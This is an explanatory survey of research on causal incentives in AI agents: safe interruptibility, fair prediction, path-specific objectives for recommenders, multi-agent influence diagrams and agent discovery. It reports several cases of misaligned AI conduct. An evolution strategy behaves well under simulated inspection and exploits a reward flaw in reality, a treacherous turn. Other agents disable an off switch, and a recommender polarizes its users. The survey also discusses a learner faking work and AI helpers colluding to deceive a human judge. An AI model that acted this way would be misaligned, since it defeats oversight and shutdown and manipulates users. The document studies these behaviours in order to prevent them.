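Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had proved in 2016 that interruptions do not affect what Q-learning learns but do affect what ordinary Sarsa learns. Jan Leike and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments in 2017 and suspected that it depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its current policy but is still unaffected by interruptions.

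### Fooling the simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four approaches in a small environment with a flaw in its reward function. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3.

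The researchers trained each algorithm in 100 runs of ten million steps, and all runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit, but blocked | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit, but blocked | −2.6 |
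| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit, but blocked | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (black-box) | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy beat this by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. AI safety researchers call it a treacherous turn when an agent behaves well until its supervisors give it more freedom. The evolution strategy learned to do this without anyone programming it to deceive, though it needed far more training data than the other algorithms.

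Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are the best choices despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. That is a good argument for using them during testing, but both agents still try to exploit the flaw and would succeed if the supervisor went away.

The other main experiments used two small grids adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but the agent then has a 90% chance of moving at random at each step. Over 10 or 15 training runs (the paper gives both numbers), Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to leave the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy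 avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Some virtual Sarsa runs went back and forth during training, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

An algorithm that ignores all overrides will ignore harmful ones too. A designer can sometimes avoid this by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out. Q-learning then treats the stumbling caused by whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor who checks a simulation.

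Langlois and Everitt also briefly tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method that raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. It behaved differently from all the other algorithms they tested, and they left the explanation to future work. This gap is significant because developers later trained language models mostly with policy-gradient methods. The experiments also used environments with only a handful of states, where an algorithm can store a separate estimate for each action in each state.

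### Unfair predictions from fair labels

A predictor trained on biased data usually reproduces the bias. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) studied how a predictor can also add unfairness that was not in its training labels. Carolyn Ashurst was at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and her three co-authors were at Oxford and DeepMind.

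They measured unfairness by the difference between two groups' average scores. Let Y be the true label and Ŷ the prediction. The introduced total variation is

|gap between the groups in Ŷ| − |gap between the groups in Y|

and a positive value means that the predictor has widened the gap. Unlike counterfactual fairness, this measure compares groups, not individuals.

Suppose a model predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. The men are 80% mathematicians and 20% statisticians, and the women are the reverse. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If the model must predict either "pass" or "fail" and is rewarded for each correct prediction, the best policy is to predict "pass" for every mathematician and "fail" for every statistician. It then predicts "pass" for 80% of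 the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 percentage points.

The graphical condition uses the d-separation test from *Agent Incentives*. An input is requisite if it can help the predictor. A graph admits an incentive to introduce total variation exactly when at least one requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, as the degree is in the hiring example. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that most realistic graphs will meet this condition.

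In the hiring example, a different training objective solves the problem. If the model is penalized in proportion to the square of its error, its best prediction is the expected label, which is 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. The gap in the predictions then equals the gap in the labels. But the larger gap returns if an employer rejects everyone with a predicted score below 0.5.

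Squared error is not always enough. In another example, equal numbers of men and women take a music course, and half of each group have high aptitude. The final test is fair: 95% of high-aptitude students pass it, whatever their gender, and so do 5% of the others. A model predicts the result from an earlier test that is biased. Every high-aptitude man passes the earlier test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. The diagram has these arrows:

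- gender → first test ← aptitude → final test
- first test → prediction

Men and women do equally well on the final test, but the model's average prediction for women is 0.04 lower. The first test is a collider, so observing it makes gender informative about aptitude. A woman who failed is more likely to have high aptitude than a man who failed, but the model can't tell them apart.

Ashurst and colleagues proved that when the best prediction is the expected label, an incentive to widen the gap can exist only if the sensitive attribute also has value of information for the predictor. Giving the model each student's gender therefore removes the incentive. This goes against the common idea that a system is fairer if it doesn't know people's gender or race. Including gender raises the score for women who failed the first test from 0.10 to 0.14, but lowers the score for women who passed from 0.905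 to 0.903. A high-aptitude woman who passed could fairly complain that the model marks her down for being a woman. In some settings the law may also prevent developers from using the attribute.

The paper also considers fairness along particular causal paths, which Everitt and colleagues had left for future work. Suppose reviewers give every applicant a score of 5, then add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. A model is trained to imitate them but is given only the applicant's degree. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it will score mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The reviewers valued both degrees equally, so the model is using the degree as a proxy for gender. An auditor might still accept the path from gender through degree to the score, since a degree is a reasonable thing to consider. The overall measure wouldn't reveal the problem either,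 because the gap between men and women is smaller in the model's scores than in the reviewers'. Methods that block only the "unfair" paths may push the bias into the "fair" ones in the same way.

Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models for each of the two conditions to see how often an incentive arises when the graph allows one. The best predictor widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the first condition and 16% of those that met the stricter one. These figures suggest that many of the graphs a test flags are harmless, though the models were random and do not represent real populations.

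### Objectives that ignore some effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed removing a recommender's incentive to change its users' preferences. Penalizing changes for the worse would require specifying which preferences people ought to have. Sebastian Farquhar was at both Oxford and DeepMind.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" (2022) calls a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political views are one example. A share price is another, since trading to move it may be illegal. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable.

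One can see how it works in an example from the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A system plans a sequence of five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but that post makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2, so a system that maximizes clicks will show pandas. To train it on a path-specific objective, the designer does the following:

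1. Choose the delicate variable Z, here the user's interest in pandas, and draw a causal graph of what affects it and what it affects.
2. Choose a default action ā that is safe, and estimate Z_ā, the value Z would take under that action. Here the interest would stay as it was at the start.
3. Score each possible action a by the utility it would earn if Z took the value Z_ā:

   score(a) = E[U given action a and Z = Z_ā]

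4. Train the system to maximize this score instead of real clicks.

If the user's interest is held at its starting level, each panda post has a 40% chance of a click. The sequence then scores only 0.66, so the system shows cats.

The estimate of Z must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would restore the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain it. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or freeze Z at its present value. Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. For instance, scoring plans by the current reward function freezes the reward function, and the 2021 redesign of the recommender froze a model of the user's opinions.

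When an agent acts over several steps, no experiment can measure the score without further assumptions. A post changes what the user does next, which affects both later clicks and later preferences. Calculating the score requires the user's behaviour after the real post for the clicks, and the same user's behaviour after the default post for the preferences. Nobody can observe both, so Dawid's objection applies here too. In a simulator, however, a programmer can run both versions with the same random numbers.

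### Two tests

In the first test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in. Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and fixed its value at "on the path". The agent took the long route after this change, because the short one appeared to be blocked whatever it did.

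Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the shorter route, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this desirable, since the agent adapts to events without causing them on purpose. But the objective gives it no reason to be careful near the person. When they counted each push as a loss of 11, the agent averaged 0.9, compared with 1 if it never slipped and −1 for the ordinary agent.

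The second test used a simulated recommender from a 2020 paper by David Krueger and colleagues. Twenty small neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and more loyal when they click. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. A network whose users have become easier to predict is more likely to survive, which creates the incentive to change users. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a service may reasonably try to earn loyalty by being good. They used the path-specific score to decide which networks to copy.

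Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the delicate variable slowed preference drift by similar amounts on average, though simulating a trusted policy slowed it slightly more. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users, reduced drift at first but led to more of it later.

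Preferences still drifted. Accurate recommenders show people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that alone strengthens their tastes. Even random recommendations caused some drift, which makes it harder to say what a safe default would be, because the experiment used a random recommender as its "trusted policy".

### Not trying to change people, and trying not to

A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But the posts that a user finds most interesting might happen to be the ones that radicalize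 them, and the recommender would then radicalize people as a side effect. Nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable. The later version of the group's 2020 preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, adds an "impact incentive" to cover effects of this kind, intended or not.

Impact measures address side effects directly by penalizing the agent for changing the variable. In a tutorial, Carey and colleagues summarized an impact measure as "avoid change" and a path-specific objective as "don't try to change". In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that under an impact measure the user's preferences still affect the agent's score, so the agent still has an incentive to control them and may, for example, try to keep users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective doesn't create this incentive,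 but it does nothing to prevent echo chambers, where people increasingly see what they already agree with. Combining the two methods would bring back some of the bad incentives.

For a recommender, the choice depends on which danger is greater. If the system is capable enough to find clever ways of steering people, removing its incentive to do so seems more important. If it is crude but its ordinary behaviour makes people more extreme, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, a path-specific objective will help only a little.

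### When the delicate variable has a double

Before the 2022 paper appeared, Armstrong and Gorman raised a different objection to the earlier recommender redesign. They imagine a game company that chooses opponents for new players. Losing to someone with an expensive mace makes a player overrate maces and buy one. To prevent this, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

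But the defeated player also learns how to use a mace. In the system's data, the players who know how to use maces are the same ones who overrate them, so it can predict purchases equally well from either fact. If it happens to rely on the players' knowledge, resetting their rankings won't stop it from matching newcomers with mace-wielders. The data might include a few players who learned about maces without overrating them, but they could be unusual, such as an artist who buys weapons for their looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on them.

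Members of the working group replied that they had never meant removing the incentive to rule out side effects, and that they had renamed the incentive the "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the system could learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating players on purpose. He seems to be right, because the theorem assumes that the system calculates utility along the arrows in the diagram, and a model that has learned from correlations may not.

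The delicate variable can also be hard to observe. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both. Another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post notes that real recommenders pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate people's original opinions from those they formed after seeing the recommendations. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, training on posts that users saw alone, would discard most of the data.

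### Independent work and recent tests

Kasirzadeh and Evans, who were not members of the group, used causal influence diagrams to analyse recommenders that use reinforcement learning. They also trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated readers of political posts. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more often. Q-learning was one of the algorithms that did not interfere with the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's experiments, because it ignores the overriding of its actions. But it does account for how its actions change the environment, which for a recommender includes the users.

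Micah Carroll and colleagues worked on the missing causal model. Ward and colleagues report that Carroll's team showed, in a toy environment, that one can infer how recommendations change a user's preferences by observing the user and the recommender interact over time. Scaling this up to real systems remained an open problem. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) instead asks what it would take for users to steer the algorithm themselves. This is hard because people often spend time on posts they don't value, which the algorithm treats as a sign that they want more.

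The closest tests from 2026 are about manipulation by language models, and they change what a model is told instead of training it on a path-specific objective. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told models to prioritize outcomes such as steering the user towards an option or making the user more dependent. This clearly changed the manipulation tactics of DeepSeek-V3.2 but had almost no effect on those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Across six tasks, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that incentives changed behaviour in bargaining and committee tasks, where they were part of the task's structure. In an inbox-sorting task, an incentive merely stated in the prompt had no effect, as the researchers had predicted. A diagram of that task based on its prompt would therefore have included a utility node that the models were not pursuing.

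## Diagrams with several agents, 2021 to 2023

Many safety proposals, such as debate, involve more than one decision maker. When several agents pursue their own goals, the best policy for each can depend on the policies of the others, so one can't determine an agent's incentives by computing a single optimal policy. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

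Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to games in 2003. In their multi-agent influence diagrams, each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. They gave a d-separation test for whether the best rule at one decision depends on the rule used at another. This test lets one break a large game into parts and solve them in turn. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues added subgames and two stricter kinds of equilibrium, and proved that these correspond to the usual concepts for game trees. In *Reasoning about causality in games*, Hammond and colleagues made the arrows causal, so one can ask what would happen if someone intervened in a game.

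### An empty threat in a store

One of the group's examples is a store that sets a price for a customer. The store knows whether it is overstocked, and the customer knows how much they want the product. The diagram has six nodes and nine arrows:

- stock → price, and stock → store's profit
- keenness → purchase, and keenness → customer's payoff
- price → purchase
- price and purchase → store's profit, and price and purchase → customer's payoff

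Suppose the full price is 10 and the half price is 5. The product is worth 12 to a keen customer and 6 to a lukewarm one, and 60% of customers are keen. A customer who doesn't buy gets 0. The store then gets 0 too, or −4 if it is overstocked and has to rent storage.

| | Keen customer's gain from buying | Lukewarm customer's gain from buying | Store's income from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 2 | −4 | 10 |
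| Half price | 7 | 1 | 5 |

A game tree branches on stock, keenness, price and purchase, so it has 31 nodes, including 16 endings. With three stock levels instead of two, the tree would have 46 nodes, while the diagram would still have six.

A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve without knowing what happens in the rest. In a tree, it consists of a node and everything after it, and it must not separate situations that a player can't tell apart. The customer can't see the stock and the store can't see how keen the customer is, so the only subgame of this tree is the whole game.

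The diagram has a smaller subgame. Finding it involves adding a node for the store's pricing rule, with an arrow into the price, and checking whether this node is d-connected to the customer's payoff given the purchase and what the customer sees. It isn't, because the customer sees the price and the stock doesn't affect the customer's payoff. One can therefore solve the customer's decision first. Keen customers buy at either price, and lukewarm ones buy only at half price.

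Half price always gives the store 5. Full price gives it 0.6 × 10 = 6 with normal stock, but 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 when it is overstocked. The store should therefore charge full price unless it is overstocked.

The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the customer threatens to buy only at half price and the store always gives in. Neither gains by deviating, because the customer would refuse the full price and the store never charges it. The customer's average payoff is 4.6, compared with 2.9 in the first solution if the store is overstocked half the time. But the threat is not credible, because a keen customer who faced the full price would gain 2 by paying it.

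A subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This requirement eliminates the threat in the diagram but not in the tree. Trembling hand perfection, another refinement, eliminates it in the tree as well. It requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the players, and if the store occasionally charged full price by accident, the keen customer would lose money by refusing.

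Hammond and colleagues proved that every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the corresponding diagram, so switching to the diagram loses no subgames. The diagram's extra subgames can also make a game faster to solve. The researchers tested games in which pairs of agents play matching pennies and one more agent depends on all of them. With nine agents, solving the diagram was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree. They chose these games to have many hidden subgames, and in a game with none the two methods take about equally long. Trees remain clearer for lopsided games, where some moves end play at once and others lead to many more decisions.

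### Giving each rule a node

Hammond and colleagues represent the dependence between policies with a mechanised causal graph. Every variable gets an extra parent that stands for the rule behind it: a decision rule for a decision, and a probability table or function for anything else. Dawid's intervention nodes did a similar job, but Hammond and colleagues also draw arrows between the rules. The store game has four:

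- customer's payoff function → customer's buying rule
- customer's buying rule → store's pricing rule
- proportion of keen customers → store's pricing rule
- store's profit function → store's pricing rule

If only 40% of customers were keen, for instance, full price would yield at most 4 and the store would always charge half, but the customer's rule would stay the same. In other games the arrows form a loop. Whether a worker should get a degree depends on how a firm hires, and how the firm should hire depends on which workers get degrees.

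The modeller also has to state how agents choose their rules. Each agent might choose a best response to the others' rules, or any rule that is nearly the best. Several sets of rules may qualify as equilibria, so a question about a game can have a different answer for each one.

A causal game is a multi-agent diagram whose arrows represent causal relationships whatever policies the agents adopt. A structural causal game adds functions and exogenous variables, as a SCIM does for one agent, which lets researchers ask what would have happened in a particular case.

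### When one AI helps to judge another

The effect of an intervention in a game can depend on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. Carey and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 tutorial with a helper AI that assists a person in judging a learning AI. They ask how the learner would behave if someone modified the helper to approve everything.

Suppose the learner gains 10 from approval, and loses 4 by working carefully and nothing by faking the work. The helper can tell careful work from faked work and gains 1 for each correct verdict, and the person follows its advice. The helper's decision is a subgame, and its best rule is to approve only careful work. The learner then gets 6 for careful work and 0 for faking, so it works carefully.

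| Intervention on the helper | Learner's work | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | careful | 6 |
| "Always approve", after the policies are fixed | careful | 6 |
| "Always approve", before the learner chooses its policy | faked | 10 |

In the mechanised graph, the later intervention sets the helper's verdict. No arrow leads from the verdict to the learner's rule, so the learner keeps the same rule. The earlier intervention sets the helper's rule, which has an arrow to the learner's rule and so affects it. Whether an intervention counts as earlier or later depends on what the learner knows, not on when the intervention is made, so a modification made long in advance but kept secret counts as an intervention after the policies are fixed.

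The difference matters for testing. If a developer swaps in a lenient helper for one trial while the learner's policy is frozen, the learner will still work carefully, and the developer may conclude that leniency is harmless. But if the learner then continues to train with the lenient helper, it has an incentive to start faking.

### Agents that forget

Koller and Milch's method works when agents have perfect recall, or at least remember enough to choose their rules one at a time. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) studied agents that remember less, such as teams whose members can't communicate fully. They distinguished forgetful agents, who forget what they saw or chose, from absent-minded ones, who can't tell whether they have already made a decision.

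In one example, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice. He has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses if the two moves differ. Bob doesn't remember what he submitted. Alice can exploit him if he always plays the same side, but if he randomizes separately each time, his two moves often differ and he loses. If Alice plays each side half the time, Bob does best by always playing one side, but then Alice would no longer want to do so. There is therefore no Nash equilibrium in which Bob randomizes independently at each decision.

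The solution is for Bob to toss one coin at the start and use the result for both moves. Game theorists call this a mixed policy. A mixed policy adds a node for the coin to the mechanised graph, with an arrow to each of Bob's decisions.

A coin toss at the start does not help every agent with a poor memory. An absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for the second and 1 for neither. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

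4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A coin tossed at the start could only choose between always exiting and always continuing, which yields at most 1. The mechanised graph shows how the two cases differ. Forgetful Bob has a separate rule for each decision, while the absent-minded driver has one rule with arrows to both, and each arrow stands for an independent draw from that rule.

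### Decision theories as places to intervene

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it compares its options. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) showed that mechanised graphs can be used to distinguish and classify the main positions.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A diagram can show the agent's decision rule as a cause of both the prediction and the choice.

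- Evidential decision theory conditions on the choice. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor expected it, so it is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) formalizes it with Pearl's interventions. The prediction stays as it was, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.
- Functional decision theory intervenes further back. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent intervenes on a fact about how its decision function behaves, not on its physical act. In this graph, that roughly means intervening on the rule. The prediction changes with the rule, so the agent takes one box.

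Evidential and functional decision theory agree in this case but differ in others. For example, if a gene caused both smoking and cancer, smoking would be evidence of cancer, but intervening on the smoker's decision rule would not change the gene.

Carey and colleagues connect this to the helper and the learner, which they worry might collude to manipulate the person instead of criticizing each other. If both are copies of one model, an agent that takes the other's behaviour as given may gain by exposing the other's faults, while an agent that reasons as if it were choosing the rule for both may find that covering for each other earns more reward. Predicting the outcome then requires knowing how the agents reason as well as what their rewards are.

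### Checking a diagram with PyCID

The group's Python library can do many of these calculations. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, built it on pgmpy, an existing package for graphical models. To check the store game, a user would:

1. List the nine arrows and state which decisions and utilities belong to which agent. The library draws the graph, which makes a missing or reversed arrow easier to spot.
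2. Ask which decision rules depend on which others. This needs no numbers. The store's rule should depend on the customer's but not the reverse.
3. Enter the options for each decision, the probabilities of the chance variables, and a formula for each payoff.
4. Compute the Nash equilibria and then the subgame perfect ones. The empty threat should be among the first set but not the second.

The library also computes the effects of interventions, according to the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists a later version that finds mixed equilibria for any number of agents. None of these features can show whether the diagram matches reality, for example whether customers don't care about the store's stock. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms still gave September 2023 as the date of the latest code, so development seems to have stopped.

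### Structural causal decision processes

The group's algorithm for finding agents in a system relies on mechanised graphs. A member of the group has since applied the single-agent models to economics. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) changes the SCIM in two ways. It allows limits on decisions, so that a consumer can't spend more than they have, and it allows inputs whose probabilities the model doesn't specify. The output of one model can then serve as the input of another.

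Their first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Savings, which equal the opening balance plus income minus spending, are the only link between the periods. One can therefore solve the second period for every possible level of savings and use the results to choose how much to spend in the first. This saves work much as solving a subgame separately does.

A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and can let the agent's patience vary. The usual models of decisions under partial information assume that an agent forms rational beliefs from what it has observed. Benthall and Lujan can instead include memory in the model, with a cost, so that the agent chooses what to remember. This could suit AI systems with limited memory, but the 2026 paper covers only one agent and leaves games, and methods for finding their equilibria, to future work. The accompanying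 software is called scikit-agent.

### What remains hard

Nobody knows a fast general method for finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium, and breaking a game into subgames helps only when the game has them. The problem is harder when players have imperfect recall, meaning they forget things they knew or did earlier in the game. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) cites a 1992 result that two-player zero-sum games become NP-hard to solve when even one player has imperfect recall.

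Mistakes are possible even in small games. Hammond and colleagues modelled a British proposal to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In their model, the first of two firms has 60% of customers, 72% of customers will switch to save more than £38, and a policy costs £206 to provide. They report that under the ban the firms would charge £288 and £250, leaving customers about £29 worse off on average, contrary to the regulator's hopes.

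But these prices do not appear to be an equilibrium of the model as described. At a gap of exactly £38, the first firm's mobile customers are indifferent. If they stay, the second firm can win all of them by cutting its price by £1, which would roughly double its profit. If they leave, the first firm can keep them by cutting its own price by £1. The predicted harm to customers is therefore doubtful.

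A game can also have several equilibria that predict different behaviour. Suppose the helper flags only 80% of faked work and never flags careful work. In one equilibrium, the learner always works carefully and the helper approves everything it doesn't flag. In a second, the learner always fakes and the helper always rejects, since careful work would then reduce the learner's payoff by 4 and earn nothing. In a third, the learner works carefully one time in six. Allowing for small mistakes by either agent doesn't rule out the second equilibrium. If someone secretly makes the helper approve everything, the learner could work carefully 100%, 17% or 0% of the time, depending on which equilibrium the agents were in.

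With Hammond and colleagues' framework, a modeller can report the answer for each equilibrium, give bounds, or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. The framework can't predict which equilibrium two trained systems will reach. For questions about what would have happened, the modeller also has to decide how far the agents' actual policies should carry over to the hypothetical case.

Hammond and colleagues made extending the four incentives to games their priority for future work. Even value of information behaves differently in games. It is never negative for a single agent, because the agent can ignore what it learns, but it can be negative in a game, because others may react to the agent being informed. For example, a store known to spot keen customers and charge them more may lose their business.

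Finally, causal games assume that all the agents know the same graph and probabilities. In the original helper example, a learner that wrongly believed the helper couldn't detect faked work would fake it, although the correct graph predicts that the learner would work carefully. An older method, networks of influence diagrams, can represent agents' differing models of a situation but does not support causal interventions. Hammond and colleagues left such disagreements aside because they add complications, although a trained system may well understand its situation differently than its developers do.

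## Defining agents, deception and human control, 2022 to 2026

The incentive tests all start from a diagram in which the analyst has already marked one node as the agent's decision and another as its utility. If the marking is wrong, the conclusions can be wrong too. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised an example in 2019. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a "critic" learns to predict the reward from each possible action, and an "actor" selects actions based on those predictions. An analyst could draw the critic as the only agent, since the actor just follows its predictions. But in that diagram neither the state of the world nor the reward has an instrumental control incentive, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence either.

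Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed to settle such cases by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The rock could be wrongly classified as an agent under a 2018 definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which is based on how far a goal helps to compress the description of a system's behaviour and so depends only on what the system actually does.

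### Finding the agent by experiment

The method uses the group's mechanised causal graphs, which have an extra node for each variable's rule. An experimenter changes a rule in every run, so that the system has time to adapt, but sets a variable in a single run, after the system has finished learning.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

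pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| p | q | Chance of cheese heading right | Chance of cheese heading left | What the mouse learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | go right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | go left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | go left |

An experimenter who did not know that the mouse was an agent could find out as follows:

1. Choose the variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and give each one a rule node.
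2. Take every pair of nodes in turn. Hold all the other nodes fixed, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds. This yields the arrows choice → position → cheese. It also yields arrows to the mouse's policy from the rule for slipping and from the rule for where the cheese is.
3. Run two more checks on each arrow between rules. Stop the variable at the arrow's tail from affecting anything else, and see whether the response persists. Then stop the variable at the arrow's head from affecting anything else, and see whether the response disappears. If both happen, label the arrow "terminal".
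4. Mark a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its rule. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the cheese rule to the policy is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the mouse still responds to the cheese rule after the first check, and it stops responding once its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from the slipping rule fails the first check because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese. Position therefore matters only as a way to get the cheese, and the method correctly labels the choice as the decision and the cheese as the utility.

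In Christiano's example, the method finds two agents, an actor and a critic. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The single-agent incentive tests do not apply to a diagram with two agents, but they can be used on a coarser one that treats the whole system as a single agent. In that diagram, both the state and the reward have an instrumental control incentive.

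Kenton and colleagues also applied the method to the recommender that Everitt and colleagues had redesigned to optimize predicted clicks. The redesign can fail if the predictor learned from ordinary browsing data, but the recommender's diagram is the same whether or not it did. The mechanised graph differs, because with such data a change in how people react to posts would change the recommender's policy. By the 2022 definition, the recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the original test detects no incentive to do so. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the graphical tests are reliable only when decision rules are the only rules that depend on other rules. They listed the papers on fairness, interruption and path-specific objectives among the applications affected.

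### Cost, and the choice of variables

The method is guaranteed to recover the right diagram only under strong assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change of rules and always break ties in the same way, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Even in the mouse example, position and cheese have four such rules each, so testing all combinations means training the mouse 16 times. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes has 256 possible rules. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster discovery algorithms exist but usually require further assumptions. They suggest using the method in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run, or as a thought experiment. Their own examples are all small diagrams that they worked through by reasoning.

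The answer also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep operating as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, the reinforcement learning process that trains a policy counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues consider this dependence on the boundary an insight into where simple systems get their goals, but it makes the definition less useful for studying a model after training.

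The choice of variables matters in the same way. Suppose a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. Each description is reasonable, so whether a variable is a decision or a utility is relative to the model.

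The method fails completely in some cases. In an assistance game (originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a person and a robot share one utility, and the method merges them into a single agent. It also fails to detect an agent that can affect its payoff only through how others respond to its policy, for example by being known to keep its promises.

### Harm compared with a default

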